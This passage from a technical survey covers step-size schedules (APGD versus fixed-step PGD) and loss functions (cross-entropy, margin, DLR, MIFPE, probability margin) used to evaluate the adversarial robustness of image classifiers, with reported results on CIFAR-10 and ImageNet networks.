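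Some researchers run fewer steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces APGD from 100 steps to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images are usually misclassified early and extra steps rarely succeed on the others. Together with other reductions in computation, this gave accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The error is small given how much less computation is needed, but it can matter because neighboring leaderboard entries are often close. A few images need far more steps than the median, thousands in some cases, so a short attack will miss them.

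### Schedules set in advance

An attack can shrink its steps during the run, so that it covers distance early and finds a peak precisely later. Gowal and colleagues start with a step size of 0.1 and divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters, so a 100-step attack takes 50 steps at 0.1, 25 at 0.01 and 25 at 0.001. They use this schedule with the Adam optimizer and the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class.

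The schedule's effect depends on $\varepsilon$ because the initial step size of 0.1 does not scale with it. On CIFAR-10, where $\varepsilon$ is about 0.031, a full step of 0.1 is wider than the range within which the attack may change a pixel, so early steps can move pixels from one end of that range to the other. The step size falls to about $\varepsilon/31$ by the end of the run. On MNIST, the initial step is a third of $\varepsilon$. Gowal and colleagues offer these values as a starting point and stress that each model needs its own tuning. They found that a schedule can partly compensate for masked gradients without many extra steps. But the schedule cuts the step size at fixed times, which may be while the current step size is still working well or long after the attack has stalled.

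### How APGD works

APGD ties the cuts to the attack's progress. For an L∞ limit, the algorithm of Croce and Hein is:

```
input: image x, true label y, threat set S(x), limit ε, number of steps N

η ← 2ε
x_0 ← a starting point in S(x)
x_1 ← the point of S(x) nearest to x_0 + η · sign(gradient at x_0)
x_best ← whichever of x_0 and x_1 has the higher loss
for k = 1, ..., N − 1:
    z ← the point of S(x) nearest to x_k + η · sign(gradient at x_k)
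    u ← x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1})
    x_{k+1} ← the point of S(x) nearest to u
    if the loss at x_{k+1} is higher than at x_best:
        x_best ← x_{k+1}
    if k is a checkpoint and condition 1 or condition 2 holds:
        η ← η / 2
        x_{k+1} ← x_best
return x_best
```

An initial step of $2\varepsilon$ spans the full width of the L∞ box. From any starting value, it moves a pixel to the edge of the box in the direction of the gradient's sign, or to the end of the valid pixel range if that comes first. The early steps therefore search the whole threat set.

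**Momentum.** Each APGD update adds 75% of the projected gradient step and 25% of the previous move to the current position. This is Polyak's form of momentum, which uses the actual change in position, so a pixel held at the edge of its range builds up no momentum. The weighting also keeps the attack from only jumping between corners. For example, if one pixel's change is measured in units of $\varepsilon$ and the loss peaks at 0.1, plain steps of $2\varepsilon$ starting from 0 visit 1, −1, 1 and −1. APGD visits 1, −0.25, 0.375 and −0.5, so it tests points inside the range even at $2\varepsilon$, its largest step size.

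**Checkpoints.** APGD considers halving the step only at certain points in the run. Let $d_j$ be the length of the $j$-th interval between them, as a fraction of $N$. The lengths are

$$d_1 = 0.22, \qquad d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06),$$

and the $j$-th checkpoint falls at step $(d_1 + \dots + d_j)N$, rounded up. Each interval is thus 0.03 shorter than the last until it reaches the minimum of 0.06. For 100 steps, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval leaves time to explore, and the later ones are shorter because small steps bring frequent but minor improvements.

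Under Condition 1, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint increased the loss. At the first checkpoint, the step size stays at $2\varepsilon$ only if at least 17 of the 22 moves increased the loss.

Under Condition 2, APGD also halves the step if it left the step unchanged at the previous checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. Suppose the loss cycles repeatedly through the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. It rises in three moves out of four, which is exactly 75% and satisfies the progress test, but Condition 2 detects the cycle because the best loss never exceeds 4. The condition doesn't apply at the first checkpoint after a halving, so APGD can keep a new step size that hasn't improved the best loss in its first interval, as long as enough moves raised the loss.

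Each time Auto-PGD (APGD) halves its step size, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best point. At the end, APGD returns the highest-loss point it has found, whereas basic PGD returns its last point.

If APGD halves its step at every checkpoint, a 100-step run on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ goes as follows:

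| Steps, numbered from 0 | Step size | In pixel levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | $2\varepsilon$ | 16 |
| 23–41 | $\varepsilon$ | 8 |
| 42–57 | $\varepsilon/2$ | 4 |
| 58–70 | $\varepsilon/4$ | 2 |
| 71–80 | $\varepsilon/8$ | 1 |
| 81–87 | $\varepsilon/16$ | 0.5 |
| 88–93 | $\varepsilon/32$ | 0.25 |
| 94–99 | $\varepsilon/64$ | 0.125 |

The smallest step the attack can take is $\varepsilon/64$. An eighth halving would reduce the step to $\varepsilon/128$, but the last checkpoint coincides with the final step, so no step uses that size.

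The checkpoint schedule scales with the iteration budget, so the first checkpoint comes at step 220 in a 1,000-step run and at step 9 in a 40-step run. A 40-step APGD run therefore differs from the first 40 steps of a 100-step run, which would halve the step size at most once. In Croce and Hein's tests with budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps, the loss rose more slowly with larger budgets but ended higher.

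### APGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ attacks. These used steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ or $2\varepsilon$, each with and without APGD's momentum. Every attack ran for 100 steps from each of five starting points. They repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, a rescaled form of the margin loss. For all three losses, the best single setting for PGD was momentum with steps of $\varepsilon/4$.

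| Loss | Networks where APGD matched or beat all six versions | Mean robust accuracy, APGD | Mean robust accuracy, best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The average gain is one to two points, but a few networks account for much of it. With cross-entropy, the mean gain over the best fixed setting is 0.84 points and the median is only 0.25. With the DLR loss, five networks contribute more than half of the total gain. On a typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a sensible fixed step size gets within a few tenths of a point of APGD. The gap was often larger on MNIST, where APGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network to 89.40% and the best fixed setting lowered it to 90.29%. The best fixed setting used the same momentum as APGD, so these gains must come from APGD's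 changing step size and its returns to the best point.

With cross-entropy, APGD did worse than at least one fixed-step version of PGD on 11 networks. The difference was below 0.1 points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six, where plain PGD with steps of $2\varepsilon$ was the strongest. With the margin loss, APGD did worse on six networks, and plain PGD with steps of $2\varepsilon$ was the strongest on all of them.

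Such large steps did worse than smaller ones on most networks, so their success here is surprising. Croce and Hein suggest that these defenses mask gradients by distorting the loss surface. Plain steps of $2\varepsilon$ always land on a corner of the permitted box, and the gradient only determines which corner to try next. They call this an informed random search. It can work when the local gradient is misleading, because it keeps trying distant points. APGD begins in a similar way but then shrinks its steps and returns to the point with the highest loss, so its later steps are wasted if the gradient there is not useful.

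Neither attack gave a good estimate on these six networks when it used cross-entropy. On one of them, accuracy was 62.0% under APGD, 57.3% under PGD with the largest steps, and 36.6% under a combination of different attacks. Step size mattered less there than the choice of loss and the use of attacks that don't rely on the same gradients.

APGD's main advantage is that it avoids bad settings. On one network with masked gradients, PGD with the DLR loss left an accuracy of 61.4% with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and 38.2% with steps of $2\varepsilon$. On a different network, trained for $\varepsilon = 0.02$, PGD with cross-entropy left 6.0% with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and 17.2% with steps of $2\varepsilon$. Someone testing a new defense doesn't know in advance which kind of network it is. Trying all six versions would find the best of them, but would take six times as much computation as one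 APGD attack. A fixed default also lets researchers compare results from different papers and keeps them from choosing a step size, even unintentionally, that makes their own defense look strong.

### A disputed comparison

Doldo and colleagues argue that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than APGD. They compared the two attacks on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, using cross-entropy loss and up to 500 steps per image. PGD gave lower accuracy on five of the networks, by 7 to 11 percentage points on four of those five.

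The large gaps are doubtful. One of the four networks, which Yair Carmon and colleagues had trained, also appears in the study by Croce and Hein, with the same limit, the same loss and 500 steps in total:

| Study | Fixed steps of $\varepsilon/4$ | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The two studies' PGD results are nearly the same, but their APGD results differ by almost eight points. The later APGD run probably had a problem, which may also explain the other three large gaps. On the remaining three networks, the attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and APGD was ahead on two.

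Doldo and colleagues make the fairer point about the original comparison that a fixed-step attack wastes its remaining steps once it enters a loop. They argue that it should restart from a new point as soon as it detects the loop. This makes better use of the same budget, but it lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points in their tests.

### Schedules from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has focused on giving each pixel its own step size. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, start from the fact that a sign step can be written as

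$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i.$$

A constant sign step is a raw gradient step multiplied by $\alpha/|g_i|$ in each coordinate $i$. Near a smooth peak the gradient approaches zero, so this multiplier becomes very large, which makes it hard for the attack to settle there.

They fix this by never letting a pixel's multiplier increase. Suppose a pixel moves by $\alpha$ when its accumulated gradient is 0.5, which then falls to 0.1. A sign step would still move the pixel by $\alpha$, but with the multiplier held at its earlier value, the pixel moves only $0.2\alpha$. They prove that this version of MI-FGSM converges on average for losses with a single peak, if the overall step size also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The experiments keep the overall step size constant, so they don't test the schedule in the proof.

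The experiments mostly measure transfer to other models. On images computed with a ResNet-50, BIM's success rate against Inception v3 fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. The new rule made success more stable as the number of steps grew, and it raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. Part of this gain may come from larger steps, which can move the image farther in total. The new method multiplies the standard MI-FGSM step of $\varepsilon/T$ by a factor between 2 and 4, which the researchers chose by a search. Both versions succeeded 100% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself.

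Results for AdaGrad have the same limitation. Tao and colleagues tested it alongside APGD on an undefended ResNet-34. AdaGrad fooled the network on 99.8% of 1,000 images and APGD on 99.6%, a difference of two images. AdaGrad does have one practical advantage. Its steps shrink according to the number already taken, so a user can extend the run at any time, whereas with APGD the user must set the total number of iterations before starting.

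The Frank–Wolfe study by Korotkova and Katrutsa compares its attacks with PGD but not APGD, and leaves adaptive step sizes to future work. None of these papers shows a new schedule beating APGD on robust networks with equal computation. Doldo and colleagues come closest to such a test, but their method is a way to run fixed steps with less computation, and their largest gains depend on the doubtful APGD figures.

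Recent improvements to APGD have come from changing parts of the attack other than the step-size rule. The conjugate-gradient attack ACG first outperformed it with the same rule and a different search direction. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) also keeps the rule and changes only the loss during the run. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, this attack lowered accuracy to 67.44%, compared with 68.23% for APGD with the DLR loss, and both took about 275 seconds. A version of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn reached 67.29% but took seven times as long.

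## Loss functions: cross-entropy, margin and scale-invariant losses

Every attack described so far tries to maximize a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. Switching to a different loss changes measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points on most adversarially trained networks, but by 40 points or more on some networks, because cross-entropy gives the attack no usable gradient there and another loss does.

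### When a higher loss is not an error

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so it can be higher at a point the classifier gets right than at one it gets wrong, as the earlier ten-class example showed. An attack that simply returns the point with the highest loss can therefore discard a misclassified point in favor of a correctly classified one.

Such reversals can happen only when the cross-entropy is between log 2, or 0.69, and $\log C$. Below log 2, the true class has a probability above 1/2, so no rival can exceed it and the answer is always right. Above $\log C$, the answer is always wrong, because the true class has a probability below $1/C$ and some rival must have more. The upper limit is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

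An attack can avoid part of the problem by checking the prediction at every step and keeping any image that the classifier misclassifies. This doesn't help when cross-entropy leads the attack elsewhere and it never reaches such an image.

### Three losses and their gradients

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum with one term for each wrong class:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

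Each term points in the direction that raises the logit of class $i$ relative to the logit of the true class $y$, and its weight is the probability of class $i$. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore pushes the input toward all the wrong classes at once, and most strongly toward the most likely of them.

The margin loss uses only the strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{Margin} = \nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y,$$

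where $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner popularized it in 2017, so many papers call it the CW loss. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so a higher margin loss can't mistake a correct answer for an error.

Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss, which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

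$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by that constant, so the loss stays the same. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong.

For logits of 2, 1 and −1, with the true class first, these are the weights that each gradient gives to the three logits:

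| Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.29 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.11 |

Maximizing cross-entropy raises the third-largest logit slightly, maximizing the margin loss ignores it, and maximizing DLR lowers it. Croce and Hein designed DLR to favor points where the runner-up's logit has reached the true class's logit but the third class's has not.

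To make the classifier choose a particular class $t$, they use a targeted form:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2} z_{\pi_3} - \tfrac{1}{2} z_{\pi_4}}.$$

The targeted form uses a different denominator because the original one can cancel with the numerator. If the target is the third-ranked class and the classifier is still right, the numerator equals the original denominator with its sign reversed, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Untargeted DLR needs at least three classes and the targeted form at least four, so neither works for a two-class problem.

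### Scaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't make a classifier more robust, but it can change the robustness that an attack measures. The next table shows the logits 2, 1 and −1 multiplied by three constants. The last column gives the true class's weight in the cross-entropy gradient, computed in single precision, the 32-bit number format that most software uses by default.

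| Multiplier | Logits | Margin loss | DLR loss | Cross-entropy | True-class weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, −1) | −1 | −1/3 | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| 10 | (20, 10, −10) | −10 | −1/3 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |
| 200 | (400, 200, −200) | −200 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top two logits grows with the multiplier, while the DLR loss stays at −1/3. At a multiplier of 200, the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero because the smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$. The other wrong class's probability also rounds to zero and the true class's rounds to exactly 1, so every term of the cross-entropy gradient is zero.

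A sign step has the same size however small the gradient is, unless the gradient rounds to zero. The sign is then also zero, and the image doesn't move. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that this happens once the top two logits differ by about 17 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision.

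Single precision causes errors well before the gap reaches 103. Above a gap of about 17, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1, although the other classes' probabilities are still positive. The gradient then loses the term that lowers the true class's logit and keeps the terms that raise the others, so the attack still moves, but in a distorted direction.

### How much the choice of loss can hide

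Matan Atzmon and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose top two logits typically differ by thousands. Croce and Hein attacked it on 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness, though it changed none of the predictions.

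The network's accuracy on the full test set was 81.30% without an attack. APGD and six fixed-step versions of PGD, all with cross-entropy and five starting points, each reduced it to exactly 78.94%. Changing the step-size rule cannot help where the loss has no gradient. With the margin loss and one of the same fixed step sizes, PGD reduced accuracy to 40.21%, close to AutoAttack's 40.22%.

The margin loss succeeded there even though it is not scale-invariant. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the loss's gradient by the same constant, so the gradient's signs don't change. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. On this network, however, avoiding softmax's exponentials mattered more than scale invariance. Untargeted DLR did slightly worse than the margin loss, leaving 44.50% accuracy under APGD.

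Two networks by Tianyu Pang and colleagues show even larger gaps. One combines their defense with adversarial training, and the other uses the defense alone. APGD with cross-entropy left 57.07% and 89.48% accuracy, while APGD with targeted DLR left 43.50% and 0.00%. This comparison changes two things at once, the loss and the switch from an untargeted to a targeted attack. Other runs in the same study help to separate them:

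| APGD attack | With adversarial training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one run | 57.07% | 89.48% |
| Cross-entropy, five starting points | 55.91% | 85.58% |
| Untargeted DLR, five starting points | 44.56% | 0.49% |
| Targeted DLR, nine target classes | 43.50% | 0.00% |

Changing only the loss, with five starting points for each loss, lowers accuracy by 11.35 and 85.09 points. Switching to the targeted attack, which makes a separate run for each target class, lowers it by only another 1.06 and 0.49 points, so the change of loss accounts for most of both gaps.

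That isn't true of every defense. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with feature scattering kept 62.03% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, 48.96% with untargeted DLR and 37.29% with targeted DLR, so changing the loss and adding targets lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

### Choosing which wrong class to pursue

Numerical trouble isn't the only way that a loss can fail. It can also send the attack toward a class that is close but out of reach. Let $a$ and $b$ be changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let the true class's logit stay at 0. Two rivals have the logits

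$$z_2 = -1 + 0.5a - 0.3b, \qquad z_3 = -1.5 - a + b.$$

Class 2 starts as the runner-up, so the margin loss raises $a$ and lowers $b$. At $(1,-1)$ the class 2 logit reaches its maximum of −0.2, and the classifier is still correct. DLR leads to the same corner, because it also pushes class 3 down. Cross-entropy gives class 3 enough weight to send the attack the other way, to $(-1,1)$, where $z_3$ is 0.5 and the classifier is wrong.

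Cross-entropy also fails when all the logits are multiplied by 10. At the starting point, the ratio of class 3's weight to class 2's drops from 0.61 to 0.007, so cross-entropy behaves almost exactly like the margin loss. The scale of the logits controls how many classes the attack takes into account, even when the gradient is at no risk of becoming zero.

In other cases, an attack fails because its loss considers many classes. Suppose there are ten classes and the runner-up's logit is $-1 + 0.6a - 0.6b$, while the other eight wrong classes all have $-1.5 - 0.25a + 0.25b$. The margin loss leads to $(1,-1)$, where the runner-up's logit reaches 0.2 and exceeds the true class's. Cross-entropy leads to $(-1,1)$, which raises the logits of the eight weaker classes, but only to $-1$. The cross-entropy is 1.40 at this correctly classified corner and 1.20 at the misclassified one, so the attack fails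 even though it maximizes its loss.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives a toy example like the first of these, in which the margin loss gets stuck and cross-entropy succeeds. But with the printed weights and perturbation limit, the classifier is right at every permitted point, so neither loss could succeed.

### Imbalanced gradients

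A related problem comes from combining two gradients of very different sizes. The margin gradient is the rival class's gradient minus the true class's. If the entries of one are typically 50 times larger than those of the other, the larger gradient determines the sign of nearly every entry in the result. The smaller gradient then has little effect on the attack, which can settle at a poor point. Xingjun Ma and colleagues call this gradient imbalance, and Antoniou and colleagues note that it can also affect cross-entropy and DLR.

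Ma and colleagues propose margin decomposition as a remedy. The attack first uses only one of the two terms, either raising the strongest rival class's score or lowering the true class's score, and later switches to the full margin loss. The next restart begins with the other term. This lets the weaker term move the image before the stronger one dominates the update.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench. With 100 steps, margin decomposition gave a robust accuracy 0.7 to 2.0 points lower than PGD with the ordinary margin loss. Part of this difference may come from the attack's own step-size schedule, which falls smoothly from $2\varepsilon$ to 0. The networks had already been evaluated with AutoAttack, so they are unlikely to include the worst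 cases of imbalance.

### Losses that fix the scale

Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before applying it. If $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two largest logits, their loss is

$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right),$$

with $T = 1$. The name stands for minimizing the impact of floating-point errors. The calculation treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it takes the gradient, so the division changes the scale without adding a new term. Logits of 400, 200 and −200 become 2, 1 and −1 again. In the example with two rivals, this rescaling also restores the successful direction after the multiplication by 10.

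They chose $T$ by experiment. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, they ran 100-step attacks, each with the gap held at a fixed $T$. The attack was strongest near $T = 1$. It failed when $T$ was above the underflow threshold, as expected, but it also weakened as $T$ approached zero.

Yu and Xu attribute the whole pattern to floating-point error: underflow at large gaps and rounding at smaller ones. They calculated that the relative rounding error in the gradient is also smallest near $T = 1$. The underflow explanation is convincing, but the rounding explanation is doubtful, because the attack's strength followed much the same pattern in half, single and double precision, apart from the point where underflow began. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single precision, so a weakness caused by rounding should have nearly disappeared.

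The weighting of the classes offers a better explanation. A large $T$ concentrates the gradient on the runner-up, a very small $T$ gives all the wrong classes nearly equal weight, and a value near 1 lies in between. This explanation is consistent with another experiment, which used underflow to remove the lowest-ranked classes from the gradient and found that the attack grew stronger as more classes were kept. That experiment also changed the scale, so it isn't conclusive.

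Whatever the reason, the loss works well. With 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size, it gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, margin or DLR on every network they tested. These are three of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
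| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

The attacks in the last column used at least 4,900 steps. On the hypersphere-embedding network, the top two logits differ by less than 1, so underflow can't explain why cross-entropy did so badly. MIFPE was weaker on MNIST, where it left accuracy up to 3.8 points above the best known figure.

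Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed $T = 1$ with a value recomputed at every step. While the classifier is still right, they choose the scale $c = t/\Delta$ that maximizes

$$c\,(1 - p_y^{(c)}),$$

where $p_y^{(c)}$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. This product is the weight on the most important part of the gradient, so making it large makes a fixed rounding error relatively small. If $c$ is tiny, so is the product. If $c$ is large, the second factor shrinks exponentially. For two classes, the best $t$ is about 1.28, and for the logits 2, 1 and −1 it is about 1.14.

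Since these values are so close to 1, a large improvement was unlikely. Compared with MIFPE, the new loss lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points and did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. The experiments give little reason to prefer the theory's rule for choosing $T$ to the constant.

### Changing the loss during a run

Antoniou and colleagues take a simpler approach, switching PGD's loss halfway through its steps. A three-stage version uses cross-entropy, then margin, then DLR. They tested these attacks on 25 robust networks, using 100 sign steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ with no momentum and no random start, so that only the loss varied.

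On all 25 networks, attacks that started with cross-entropy and then switched to the margin or DLR loss beat attacks that used either of their two losses alone. On one ImageNet network, accuracy fell to 38.78% with cross-entropy alone, 38.04% with DLR alone, and 35.26% with 50 steps of cross-entropy followed by 50 of DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR improved on the better single loss by an average of 1.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.29 on ImageNet. Switching from margin to DLR changed almost nothing, presumably because the two losses are too similar.

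Even with a fixed step size, the three-stage attack also beat untargeted APGD on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Measurements of the distance between successive steps suggest that changing the loss makes the attack search more widely. Both results are evidence for mixing different losses rather than further refining a single one.

The order matters. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried both orders within APGD, using one loss to initialize the attack and the other for its main loop. As they describe the method, the first loss supplies only the gradient computed before the loop. That gradient can still have a large effect, because APGD's first step has size $2\varepsilon$ and crosses the whole threat set. Here are two of their results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, on a network for photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and one for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs:

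| APGD loss | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.27% | 37.43% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 67.51% | 36.45% |
| DLR | 66.21% | 32.52% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 65.11% | 31.44% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR with extra early steps | 64.72% | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR | 64.02% | 31.28% |

The extra steps maximize the negative of targeted DLR, with the tenth-ranked class as the target. While the classifier is still correct, this lowers the logits of the true class and the tenth-ranked class and raises those of the third- and fourth-ranked classes, which ordinary DLR would lower or ignore. The attack returns to ordinary DLR when the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images.

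In the eight settings with a single start, this version came within 0.01 to 0.70 points of targeted APGD and took an eighth to a fifth of the time. The result fits the two toy examples. Cross-entropy is useful early, before the attack has found a promising class, and a margin-type loss is useful later, when the attack needs to raise that class's score above the true class's.

### The probability margin loss

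Xie and colleagues designed a loss that makes a similar transition by itself. It is the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_{\max} - p_y,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes. Its gradient is a weighted combination of two others:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{PM} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max}).$$

The first term is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, and the second comes from a targeted cross-entropy whose target is the strongest rival class. With equal weights, the two terms would sum to the gradient of the ordinary margin loss, since $-\log p_y + \log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - z_y$. When the classifier is confident and $p_y$ is much larger than $p_{\max}$, the gradient of the probability margin loss comes mostly from the cross-entropy term. Near the decision boundary, the two probabilities are almost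 equal, and the gradient points in the same direction as that of the margin loss.

In ordinary PGD or APGD, it beat cross-entropy, DLR and margin losses on all 29 networks, by 0.03 to 1.56 points over the best of the three. The gains were largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points with APGD. The probability margin attack (PMA) combines this loss with the two stages of margin decomposition. In the recommended single-run setting, it lowers $p_y$ for 25 steps and then uses the full loss for 75. Lowering $p_y$ gives the same sign steps as raising cross-entropy, so PMA also starts with cross-entropy and then changes to a margin.

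The following table compares the losses on four of the networks. Every attack except AutoAttack ran for 100 steps, and all but the last two used ordinary PGD. The mixed classifier combines the outputs of two models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, Swin-L | ImageNet, mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.60% | 48.19% | 59.47% | 67.55% |
| DLR | 71.61% | 43.93% | 59.80% | 61.05% |
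| Margin | 71.56% | 43.90% | 59.31% | 59.79% |
| Probability margin | 71.34% | 43.66% | 57.97% | 59.20% |
| MIFPE | 70.82% | 43.03% | 57.58% | 62.53% |
| Alternating losses | 70.87% | 43.00% | 57.50% | 59.29% |
| PMA | 70.67% | 42.83% | 57.35% | 58.65% |
| AutoAttack | 70.70% | 42.68% | 57.26% | 58.31% |

In ordinary PGD, MIFPE and the alternating losses each beat the probability margin loss on 28 of the 29 networks. The exception was the ImageNet mixed classifier, where MIFPE did more than three points worse. Much of PMA's strength therefore seems to come from its two stages and step sizes. Within the same two-stage attack, replacing the ordinary margin with the probability margin lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.55 points.

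In Xie and colleagues' results, PMA narrowly beat AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 networks and tied it on a third, although they describe all three as wins. PMA was at most 0.37 points behind on the others. In a timing test, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

This speed made a test on a million images practical. Xie and colleagues took the images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web pictures, after removing unavailable images, icons and outliers. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the test counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's prediction. By this measure, five leading ImageNet networks kept more than 59% of their predictions on the ImageNet test set but less than 19% on the new images. On the new images, the percentage kept was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy.

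Xie and colleagues present the drop as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. The number of images is unlikely to be the cause, because a random sample of 10,000 gave similar results, with PMA leaving 16.5% to 18.0% of predictions unchanged. The new images differ from the training images, and many may not show any ImageNet class. A prediction on such an image is easier to change. The test shows that the choice of loss still matters on unfamiliar images, and it mattered most for the mixed classifier. In the sample, PGD with cross-entropy left 29.5% of that model's predictions unchanged, while PMA left 17.4%.

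### No loss is reliable on every network

The best loss varies even among networks without obvious gradient problems. Of the single losses Antoniou and colleagues tested, margin was the strongest on 22 of the 25 networks, cross-entropy was the strongest on two, and those two losses tied on one. DLR was never the strongest. Cross-entropy was 4.1 points worse than margin on one CIFAR-10 network and 1.2 points better on another.

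DLR does better when a test includes defenses that mask gradients. Croce and Hein compared each loss's best result across all step sizes and found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks, but never more than 5 points better. An evaluator might choose DLR to avoid severe failures, or the margin loss if average results on ordinary networks matter more.

The worst cases differ even more. For each attack in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein recorded its largest shortfall from the best of the four attacks on any deterministic network. This was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, on Pang's network without adversarial training, and less than 12 points for APGD with targeted DLR. The latter shortfall occurred on a network with discontinuous outputs, where a gradient-free attack did better, so changing the loss alone could not be expected to eliminate it.

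APGD with cross-entropy beat untargeted DLR by 0.6 to 5.4 points on all nine classifiers in the study that add randomness to their calculations. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary of such a classifier may be classified correctly on the next random draw. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error, so the error is more likely to persist.

The newer losses have not been tested on equally difficult networks. Xie and colleagues used top-ranked networks, most of which probably do not have severely masked gradients. The probability margin loss still depends on softmax, so with logits of 400, 200 and −200 its gradient is exactly zero in single precision, as is cross-entropy's. It would probably fail on the network by Atzmon and colleagues unless the attacker rescaled the logits first.

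MIFPE works well on that network but fails on others. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to maximize its distance from the decision boundary, Yu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47.24% with MIFPE and 47.05% with their improved version, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%. The seven-point gap that remained after two rounds of improvement to the loss is good evidence that one untargeted loss can't replace a varied set of attacks. An evaluation of an unfamiliar defense should at least include attacks with both cross-entropy and a margin-type loss, and a count of the cross-entropy gradient entries that are exactly zero.

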